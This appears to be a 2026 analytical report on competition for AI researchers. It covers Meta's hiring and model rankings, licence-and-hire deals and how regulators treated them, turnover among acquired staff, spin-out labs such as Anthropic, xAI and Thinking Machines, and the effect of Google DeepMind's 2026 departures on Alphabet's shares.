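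Meta did not hold joint second place for long. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Meta was probably third at best. Meta had a clearer lead on price among smaller models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Muse Ember cost $0.14 per task, about a third as much as an Anthropic model with the same score. Muse Wonder, a larger Meta model, scored eight points higher but cost about 50 times as much per task.

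Rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, cover a longer period. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026) lists the top five models each July. A Llama model was fifth in 2024, no Meta model made the list in 2025, and Muse Spark 1.1 was fifth in 2026. On this measure, Meta had regained the place its old team held in 2024. Among companies, it rose from fourth in 2024, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to second in 2026, when all four models above it were Anthropic's.

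### What did Meta's money buy?

Meta got back into the leading group within a year, which many people in the industry would have thought unlikely after Llama 4, but it did not get a clear lead. The hiring also seems to have worked faster than the two-year dip among Wall Street analysts would suggest. Meta's recruits came from several labs and had to learn to work together, yet they produced a competitive model in ten months.

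But Meta changed much more than its staff. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes a 14-month "ground-up overhaul" in which the company rebuilt its training software and trained the new models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Meta attributes part of Muse Wonder's improvement to larger and stronger base models, which take more compute to train. Meta reported capital spending of $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, more than it had paid for its stake in Scale, and forecast $115–135 billion for 2026.

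Even extravagant pay can be a reasonable bet when a company spends far more on buildings and equipment. Suppose Meta hired 50 researchers at an average of $50 million a year each. They would cost $2.5 billion a year, or 2 per cent of a $125 billion budget for buildings and equipment, and would pay for themselves if they made that equipment 2 per cent more useful. But an improvement that small would be hard to detect among all the other changes.

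We can't isolate the effect of the recruits without a company like Meta that bought the same chips but kept its old team, and the nearest real comparisons are poor. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54. Moonshot had far less money than Meta, so a company didn't need a huge hiring budget to reach the leading group. Hiring may still have been the fastest way for Meta to get there, since its existing team had just produced Llama 4.

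### How a licence-and-hire deal works

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a start-up mainly to employ its staff. Since 2024 large technology companies have often used a variant in which they don't buy the start-up at all. In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company pays to license the start-up's technology, and the start-up's leaders and many of its staff join the company that paid. A typical deal has four steps:

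1. The buyer pays the start-up for a licence. It is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can go on using its technology and license it to others.
2. The start-up passes much of the money to its shareholders, who include investors, founders and employees with shares.
3. The founders and the staff whom the buyer wants resign and sign individual contracts with the buyer, often with new awards of shares.
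4. The start-up carries on as a separate company under a new chief executive, with its remaining staff, customers and brand.

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the chatbot company Inflection AI set the pattern for hiring a team without buying its company. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and reportedly paid about $620 million to license its technology, plus $30 million for its promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got an immediate return, and the company continued with a smaller staff and sold AI to businesses. When Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, it also received a licence to Adept's systems and datasets.

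Buyers have reasons to prefer this to a merger. They can choose which employees to take, and they can leave behind unwanted products, debts and legal claims. They can also finish quickly, which matters when the staff might accept other offers. A large merger in the United States usually has to wait at least 30 days for the authorities to review it, and much longer if they investigate.

When a company hires a start-up's leaders, the employees left behind can do badly. OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, for a reported $3 billion in 2025. When that deal collapsed in July, Google paid for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 others. More than 200 employees remained, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later. Start-up employees who have seen this happen may reasonably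 ask for more salary and place less value on shares.

The table compares the main deals, and most of the prices are press estimates. It includes the Scale deal, although Meta bought shares rather than a licence.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | How long the leaders stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff | Suleyman at least two years |
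| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan and key employees | Luan about 20 months |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Shazeer about 22 months |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang and a small group | Wang at least 15 months |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | Mohan at least four months |
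| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, Sunny Madra and most of the staff | Not known |
| Nvidia–Essential AI, 2026 | Undisclosed | Ashish Vaswani and his team | Not known |

The prices aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia was paying for Groq's chip technology as well as its engineers. Axios reported that Nvidia acqui-hired Essential AI in 2026, and the main attraction there was the team. Essential AI's co-founder Vaswani is another of the Transformer's inventors.

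Two of the three leaders who moved in 2024, Luan and Shazeer, had left within two years. Three people are too few to calculate a departure rate, and the two who left may have stayed just long enough to collect their full payments, as discussed in the section on pay and contracts. But their departures show that a company can buy a team and still lose its leaders.

### What did Noam Shazeer cost Google?

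Shazeer helped Google build LaMDA, one of its first chatbots based on a large language model. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn it into a product. Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Shazeer then founded Character.AI with De Freitas, who had worked with him on LaMDA. Google brought both back in August 2024 by licensing the start-up's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and in June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI (Kahn, 2026).

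Google's $2.7 billion paid for more than Shazeer's 22 months of work, so dividing one by the other, which gives about $123 million a month, overstates what he cost. Google also got De Freitas, about 30 other employees and a licence that did not expire when Shazeer resigned. Much of the payment went to Character.AI's investors, and Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose, for illustration, that the licence was worth $700 million to Google and that Shazeer accounted for half the value of the people it hired. His share of the price would be $1 billion, or about $45 million for each month he worked there. If Google went on using his work for two years after he left, the cost would fall to about $22 million for each month of benefit. These figures exclude his pay at Google. Kahn thinks Shazeer was probably among the DeepMind researchers who received special stock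 options to keep them from leaving.

Google also kept Shazeer away from its competitors for 22 months. If he would otherwise have strengthened OpenAI in 2024, Google would have benefited from the delay even if he had done little work there.

It is harder to say what he achieved there. Shazeer helped lead the work on Gemini, Google's family of models. In April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three models ahead of Muse Spark on the Intelligence Index, but by June, according to Kahn, Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on various leaderboards. Shazeer was still at Google during both periods. Current and former employees told Kahn that the complaints about bureaucracy and caution that had led him to leave Google were still valid, even after the company had paid a great deal to bring him back.

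### Do acquired employees stay?

Larger studies of acquired employees cover ordinary technology workers and predate the current deals. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2018) used American Census records linking workers to their employers to compare people who joined a company when it bought their start-up with regular hires. In the first year, 33 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires.

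A company that acquires a team of 30 can therefore expect to lose about ten of them within a year, compared with three or four if it had recruited 30 people in the ordinary way. Acquired workers also leave at a much higher rate than the 11 to 20 per cent a year implied by SignalFire's retention figures for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

Kim argues that acquired workers leave because they did not choose their new employer. Someone who applies to Google presumably wants to work there, but someone who joined a 20-person start-up may have been trying to avoid companies like Google. To test this, he estimated workers' preferences from their peers' choices, and found that those who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave. Acquired workers who left were also more likely to found companies, many of which appeared to compete with the buyer.

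In *Acquihired: Retained or Turned Over?*, Weiyi Ng and Toby Stuart studied acqui-hires specifically and also found that acqui-hired employees left sooner than comparable people whom technology companies had recruited individually. Buyers in these deals have strong reason to keep the staff, so the higher turnover is not just the result of companies dismissing people they never wanted.

These results may not carry over fully to licence-and-hire deals. In an ordinary acquisition, employees don't choose their new employer, but in a licence-and-hire deal the buyer makes individual offers, and people who dislike the new employer can refuse. If Kim is right that lack of choice causes the high turnover, those who accept should stay longer than the acquired employees in his study. The founders have the most choice, since they negotiate the deal, but they are also the most likely to want to run a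 company again.

### How competition authorities have treated these deals

Legislators wrote merger law mainly for companies that buy shares or assets, so it was unclear at first whether a licence combined with job offers would count as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's team and licensed its technology, and the authority held that the team, its know-how and the licence together made up part of a business. It cleared the deal after a first-stage review because Inflection was a weak competitor to the leading chatbots.

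A review that looks mainly at a start-up's existing products can miss the purpose of such a deal. Inflection had few customers, and Microsoft paid for what Inflection's researchers might do next. If talent decides which companies lead in AI, a deal could substantially reduce future competition while barely changing current market shares.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too small for the usual EU rules to apply. Seven member states therefore asked the Commission to take the case. That September, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission couldn't accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a merger themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter without a decision. Two months later, Germany's competition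 authority said that it could in principle treat the hiring of a team as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for it to review this deal.

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets. Non-exclusive licences and non-voting shares, such as Meta's stake in Scale, usually fall outside this requirement. The authorities can still investigate deals that companies didn't have to report. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly inquired into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, and the Justice Department into the Character.AI deal in 2025. In January 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would look at whether companies were using acqui-hires to avoid merger review. None of the earlier inquiries had led to a court challenge by then.

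Even an authority that won such a case would have trouble undoing the deal. It could order the buyer to give up a licence or sell its shares, but it couldn't make the researchers go back to their old jobs.

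## Can researchers who leave build a rival lab?

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can also start a spin-out, a company founded by people who left an established firm in the same field. A spin-out that grows into a serious competitor can hurt the old employer more than ordinary resignations do. The most successful example in AI is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Spin-outs have a long history in other industries, and most founders needed more than their own skill, although Anthropic's success seems to show that a good enough team can catch up with the company it left.

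### From Shockley to the "Fairchildren"

In 1957 eight scientists quit the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor founders*, he was a brilliant engineer but not a good manager. The eight had tried and failed to have him replaced as head of the laboratory, so they founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which perfected a process for making silicon chips. In his Brookings essay, Bahat places the researchers who quit OpenAI to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence in the same tradition.

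The eight also had money and good luck. According to PBS, they obtained a $1.3 million investment from the businessman Sherman Fairchild. A month after they started, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the space race increased demand for silicon transistors.

Fairchild then lost its own people in the same way. The Computer History Museum (2007) counts 65 companies, nicknamed "Fairchildren", that grew out of it. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, the best known of the eight founders, left after about 11 years to found Intel in 1968.

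### Do strong employers produce strong spin-outs?

The economist Steven Klepper traced which companies spun out of which in industries such as cars and lasers. He found that successful firms tended to produce more spin-outs than weak ones, and that their spin-outs tended to do better. AcaWiki's *Employee startups in high-tech industries* summarises the competing explanations. In one, employees learn from their employer and then use the knowledge to compete with it. Another likens spin-outs to children of their parent firms. Klepper's *Spinoffs* (2009) reviewed a decade of evidence and concluded that many questions remained.

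Klepper also used inheritance to explain why industries cluster in places like Detroit and Silicon Valley. *Do spinoff dynamics or agglomeration externalities drive industry clustering?* (Boschma, 2015) describes his view that a cluster grows because capable firms give rise to other capable firms. The traditional explanation is that firms benefit from being near each other.

The most detailed test of this question comes from computer disk drives, an industry where the technology changed very quickly. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) followed disk-drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Of 153 new entrants, 40 were spin-outs, meaning that at least one founder had worked for an existing disk-drive maker the year before. The average spin-out had two or three such founders. All of them had held senior jobs, and 72 per cent of them came from research engineering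 or production.

The researchers measured technical know-how by how much data a company could fit on a square inch of disk, as a fraction of the figure for the best drive of the same diameter that year. A company that made two sizes, one matching the best drive and one holding half as much per square inch, would score 0.75. Spin-outs scored 0.14 higher than start-ups with no connection to the industry and were more likely to survive than any other type of entrant.

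Spin-outs from stronger parent companies did only slightly better. If one parent scored 0.2 higher than another, its spin-outs scored about 0.03 higher on average. We can't tell from the study whether founders learned their skills from strong employers or whether those employers had hired better people in the first place.

Only 4 of the 40 spin-outs started out technically behind their parent. The measure favours new companies, though, so the figure is less worrying for AI labs than it looks. A parent's score was an average over all the drive sizes it made, including older ones it might have neglected, while a new company could start with a single up-to-date drive.

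Companies that didn't use their own inventions were especially likely to lose people. Staff at Seagate and Miniscribe developed a 3.5-inch drive, and when the two companies decided against selling it, disaffected employees founded Conner Peripherals. Noam Shazeer similarly left Google in 2021 because it was slow to release a chatbot.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a company strong in both technology and opening new markets produces fewer spin-outs than one strong in only one. But their estimates suggest the difference is small. A company with the top score on both would produce about 22 per cent fewer spin-outs than one with the top score for technology and zero for new markets. A lab that turns its research into products quickly may therefore still lose people who want to start companies.

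Departing researchers might do better running the same project inside their old company. The Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts* describes research comparing spin-outs with new units set up by their parent companies. The units performed better, although 64 per cent of spin-outs survived to age three, compared with 59 per cent of the units. The survival gap had mostly disappeared by age seven, and it may partly reflect inexperienced founders taking longer to realise that they should shut down.

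### How Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. Early in 2021 he founded Anthropic with six other people from OpenAI: Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute. The group disagreed with OpenAI's direction, particularly on safety.

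Anthropic had trained a first version of its model, Claude, by the summer of 2022, but it didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Anthropic first caught up in March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the voting site now called Arena. OpenAI regained first place within weeks.

Some of the people who built GPT-3 therefore took about three years to match OpenAI's best model. They started with what OpenAI knew in 2020, but OpenAI kept improving its methods while they built a company.

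By July 2026 Anthropic had the top four models on Arena. It also led on Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which AI model made them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reproduces Design Arena scores of 1,333 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 73-point lead means people would prefer the Claude app about 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI has stayed close. It had the second-best model on the Intelligence Index in November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

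Anthropic's sales took longer to catch up than its models. At the end of 2025 its annualized revenue was about $9 billion, while OpenAI's was more than $20 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. OpenAI had just reported revenue of about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Anthropic was clearly growing faster.

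### How much did Anthropic's founders contribute?

The founders' skills best explain Anthropic's early progress. They knew how OpenAI had built GPT-3 and could predict what a bigger model would do, so they had a working model within about 18 months. Their reputation also helped them raise $124 million in May 2021, before they had a product.

That money would not have paid for much at the frontier. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a lab also has to pay for experiments and staff. By the time Claude 3 Opus came out, Anthropic's investors had put in or promised more than $7 billion, most of it from Amazon and Google. Both companies compete in cloud computing with Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's main backer and cloud supplier, so they had their own reasons to support a rival to OpenAI. They could also provide chips as well as cash.

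Later recruits have done most of the work on recent models. If Anthropic's research and engineering staff kept growing at the 152 per cent a year that Zeki reports, it would be about 40 times larger after four years. Even if nobody left, the original staff would then make up only 2.5 per cent of the total.

The founders chose many of those recruits and set the company's strategy, including the focus on models and coding that Second Thoughts credits for much of Anthropic's success. All seven stayed, which may have encouraged others to stay. But people are less likely to leave a successful company, so Anthropic's low turnover is partly a result of its progress.

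We can't tell how much each cause contributed, because the founders attracted both the investors and the recruits. A useful comparison would be a different team with similar funding, and xAI comes fairly close.

### xAI and Mistral

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, started xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers and engineers. Most came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, but they had not worked together as a single team. In February 2025, an early version of its Grok 3 model reached first place on Arena. xAI caught up in about two years, a year less than Anthropic took.

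By the end of 2024 xAI had raised about $12 billion, and it trained Grok 3 in Memphis on one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips. It also started later, when companies had published more about how to build language models and more people had experience building them. xAI's case suggests that capital and good individual recruits can be enough to reach the frontier without an established team.

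All 11 of Musk's original colleagues had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. Yet in July the company's Grok 4.5 scored 1,271 on Design Arena, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Thinking Machines Lab. That ranking covers only one skill, building web apps, and the colleagues had left recently enough that the model could still have included much of their work.

Mistral had an excellent team but much less money. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found the company in Paris in April 2023. Lample and Lacroix had helped create LLaMA, the model whose leak prompted the Google memo about moats. Within eight months Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT, released a year earlier.

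Mistral has not caught up with the leaders since. It had raised nearly €3 billion by September 2025, about a quarter of what xAI had raised by the end of 2024. It may not need to match the leaders to do well as a business, because some European companies and governments want a supplier outside the United States.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with an unusually experienced team. In July it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

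Four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders left within a year. After Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, went with them. Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph, and the two companies gave different accounts of why.

Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that she blamed the strain of running a start-up for harming her health and hoped for a role with a narrower scope. A founder has to recruit, raise money and manage people, and an excellent researcher may not want to do that for years.

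A third of the team at Mira Murati's startup had left by November, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a report on the Russian business site rb.ru.

Thinking Machines Lab still built a large model. Its first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a tool for adapting other companies' open models to particular tasks. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, images, audio and video. The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presents it as a good base for customers to adapt.

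Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). That made it the best American open-weight model at the time, but it was about ten points behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 19 behind the leader. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final stage of Inkling's training used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

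A smaller version scored within a point of Inkling with less than a third as many parameters, so the remaining researchers seem good at making small models perform well. They were already training more powerful successors.

Investors don't seem to think the departures ruined Thinking Machines Lab. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the company was in talks to raise $5–6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. It was still preparing the round in November. At that price, the company would be worth more than three times as much as in July 2025, despite losing most of its co-founders.

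However, this is weak evidence about the team's quality. Nvidia would provide about half the money, and it makes the chips that Thinking Machines uses. A chip company can gain from financing a customer even if that customer never leads the industry.

### Labs that are hard to judge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company raised $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in April 2025. Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever replaced him. Sutskever had said the lab might release nothing until it made a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and easier to control. It had not released a model by January 2026, when Kahn and Goldman wrote about it.

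A research lab can stay silent for years, but outsiders then can't tell whether it is succeeding slowly or failing. The disk-drive study would have excluded such a lab because it counted only firms that had made a product.

Several recent spin-outs come from DeepMind. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its seed round and was valued at $5.1 billion. Four senior Google researchers started Discovery Loop in August 2026.

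### What the spin-outs have in common

A model counts as frontier-level in the table if it was at or near the top of a major public ranking when the company released it. Each funding figure is the total raised by the date given, and Anthropic's includes some money that had been promised but not yet paid.

| Company | Founded | Founders' former employers | Money raised | Time to a frontier-level model | Founders remaining |
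|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | Over $7 billion by March 2024 | About 3 years | 7 of 7 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Mostly Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | About $12 billion by end of 2024 | About 2 years | 1 of 12 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | Nearly €3 billion by September 2025 | None so far | 3 of 3 |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Over $2 billion by October 2025 | None so far | 2 of 2 |
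| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Mostly OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | No model by January 2026 | 2 of 3 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | About $2 billion by July 2025 | None so far | 2 of 6 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | $1.1 billion in 2026 | Too early to say | Silver |

Two of the seven companies have reached the frontier, but that is not a reliable success rate because the table suffers from survivorship bias. Every company in it raised at least $1 billion from investors, and researchers who left a lab and failed to raise money don't appear.

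Large companies have also absorbed the teams of some earlier start-ups. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Essential AI all had founders from leading labs, and none became a lasting rival to its founders' old employers. Including these four lowers the share to two out of 11.

Some of the newer companies may still succeed. Thinking Machines released Inkling 17 months after its launch. At the same age, in the summer of 2022, Anthropic had not released any model. If we count only companies that are more than three years old, and include the four whose teams were absorbed, two out of seven succeeded. That is a better comparison, but seven companies are far too few to predict how the next spin-out will do.

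Funding matches the companies' results better than founder retention does. Anthropic and xAI, the two that reached the frontier, had each raised more than twice as much as any other company in the table. Keeping the founders doesn't separate the successes from the rest, since Anthropic kept all of them, xAI lost all but Musk, and Mistral kept all of them without catching up. Part of the link with funding may be because investors give more to companies that are already doing well. But Anthropic and xAI raised these sums before their models caught up, so the money can't simply have been a reward for catching up.

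Chinese labs are a partial exception. DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models with much less money than the leading American labs, but Kahn and Goldman point out that the Chinese and American labs don't compete for the same researchers. A Chinese start-up may therefore keep its staff more easily than an American one whose employees get offers from Meta and OpenAI.

### What a departing team needs besides itself

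A departing team needs a lot of compute, and the amount has grown quickly. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Thinking Machines raised roughly $2 billion that year, which would have covered less than three months of that spending. The $5–6 billion it was discussing raising in 2026 would cover about six weeks of OpenAI's total compute budget for the year.

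A new lab has few customers to serve, so it can use most of its chips for research. But it may have trouble getting enough chips, since Nvidia gives priority to companies that buy in enormous volumes.

Researchers who leave benefit from finding a backer with its own reason to want another lab. Amazon and Google wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Nvidia benefits from more customers that train large models. Such backers may be more patient than ordinary investors, but they can support several labs at once or change their minds.

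The team also has to stay together long enough to finish something. Google and Meta have offered researchers shares that they can sometimes turn into cash within months, while a start-up's shares may take years to pay out. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. The researcher suggested that OpenAI might also have wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. Anthropic had less of this pressure when it started in 2021, because no company was then making offers like Meta's in 2025.

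Researchers are more likely to turn down such offers if they know what they are building and think it matters. Some staff at Thinking Machines were frustrated that the company's product plans were unclear, though the former OpenAI researcher said the company had since resolved this. Anthropic's founders had left over the same disagreement about safety, which gave them a reason to stay together before they had a product.

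These requirements give an established lab some protection against employees who leave to compete with it. Even if they take all of the lab's knowledge with them, they need billions of dollars and a few years to use it at the same scale. The protection is weaker when the lab's rivals have spare money and chips, because those rivals can gain from financing the people who leave.

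## What happens to a company that loses its leading researchers?

Google DeepMind is the best recent test of how a company copes with losing its leading researchers. In the summer of 2026 it lost a Nobel laureate, its chief scientist and all three leaders of Gemini, its main family of models. Less than two months after the last of them left, Google announced a new model that put it back among the leading AI companies. The order of events makes this much weaker evidence than it seems that a large company can do without its top researchers.

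### Who left Google DeepMind in 2026

David Silver left DeepMind early in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence. On 18 June Noam Shazeer announced he was moving to OpenAI. The next day John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic after nine years at DeepMind. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for the protein model AlphaFold. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

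By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, adds that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the previous year, to Gemini and to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Google's management had therefore broken up much of the team before Jumper resigned.

The biggest group left on 5 August, when Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le quit to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Dean was DeepMind's chief scientist and had worked at Google since 1999. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini together. The project therefore lost all three of its leaders in seven weeks.

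On the same day, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three engineers said in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, but Google denied it.

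The founders of Discovery Loop left as a team that already worked well together. In *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs and Dean), Dean writes that the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years, and that the company's mission is to automate machine learning, science and engineering. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists Alphabet among the first investors, behind the lead investors, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Google will supply the start-up's cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

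That arrangement softens the loss for Google. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Alphabet's shares in it will gain value and Google will have a growing cloud customer. Google had no such deal with OpenAI over Shazeer. Jumper's case is in between. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but a small share of Anthropic's gains is a poor substitute for employing him.

### What was the talent worth to investors?

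Alphabet's shares fell 5 per cent on Monday 22 June, the first day of trading after Jumper's announcement. That took about $225 billion off the company's market value, according to the finance site Parameter. Some reports gave bigger losses because they used prices from earlier in the day, when the shares were down as much as 7 per cent (Quartz, 2026).

The $225 billion may overstate the value of the two researchers, because investors were also selling other technology shares that day. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) gives prices from around midday, when Alphabet was down 6 per cent and had lost about $256 billion, or roughly $43 billion per percentage point. If Alphabet would otherwise have moved like its peers, only the amount by which it fell further than they did could be due to the resignations.

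| Compared with | Their fall at midday | Alphabet's extra fall | Value of the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.8% | 1.2 points | About $50 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 3.6% | 2.4 points | About $100 billion |
| Meta or Microsoft | About 3% | 3 points | About $130 billion |

So the estimate ranges from $50 billion to $130 billion depending only on the comparison used. Alphabet's stock also recovered about a percentage point by the close, which would shrink all three estimates unless the other companies' stocks recovered too.

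A fund manager told Reuters that the cause was anxiety about how much technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure. Share prices that day fit this explanation, since most chip companies rose while the companies that buy the chips fell. Alphabet, one of the biggest buyers, planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), and Quartz notes that it had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since the previous October.

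Alphabet had other bad news. In an interview published the day before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described AI as increasingly commoditised, which might hurt Alphabet more than Amazon because Alphabet sells its own leading models. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) reports that a California court had also refused Google and YouTube a new trial in a case about whether their platforms were addictive for young people. Comparing Alphabet with its peers does not remove the effect of news that mainly concerns Alphabet.

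Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline* also attributes the fall to Alphabet's stake of about 5 per cent in SpaceX, whose shares dropped more than 10 per cent that day. The stake can explain only a little of Alphabet's fall, because a 10 per cent drop in SpaceX's shares would cost Alphabet $5 billion for every trillion dollars that SpaceX was worth.

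Alphabet's shares rose by 1.17 per cent on 18 June, the day Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, according to *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer’s Jump to OpenAI a ‘Coup’* (Ehsan, 2026). Shazeer was running Gemini, while Jumper worked mainly on science. If investors were valuing each person's contribution to Google's main AI product, Shazeer's departure should have hurt the shares more than Jumper's. However, *Google VP of Engineering Noam Shazeer Resigns From Tech Giant* (Raghunath, 2026) shows the shares down 3 per cent at $364 on 17 June. If word of Shazeer's move got out early, some of the reaction may have come then.

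Investors more likely took two resignations in two days as a sign of trouble inside DeepMind. Unlike outsiders, researchers know how the unreleased models are doing. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told reporters that the resignations raised the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent". Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that Jumper would leave unless he thought the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better. Kahn considered that much worse news for Google than a departure for money.

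The $100 billion figure also seems too large to be the value of two people's work. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for Shazeer, about 30 colleagues and a licence. If the two men's future work had been worth $100 billion to Google, the company could have offered each of them $10 billion to stay and still come out $80 billion ahead.

Morningstar's *Alphabet* kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share because Google would still have its chips, data centres, cloud business and apps after the researchers left. Cai reports that the shares fell by 4 per cent when Dean's group left and Hassabis changed jobs in August. That figure isn't adjusted for the wider market either, and it combines the effects of four resignations and a change of leadership.

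At most, the June fall shows that investors saw the departures as bad news, perhaps worth tens of billions of dollars. We can't tell how much of that came from losing the researchers' own work, from fear that others would follow, or from what their leaving revealed about the lab.

### How Google's models did

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it outperformed all its rivals. But by the time Kahn wrote about the June resignations, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, so most of the decline came before Shazeer and Jumper left.

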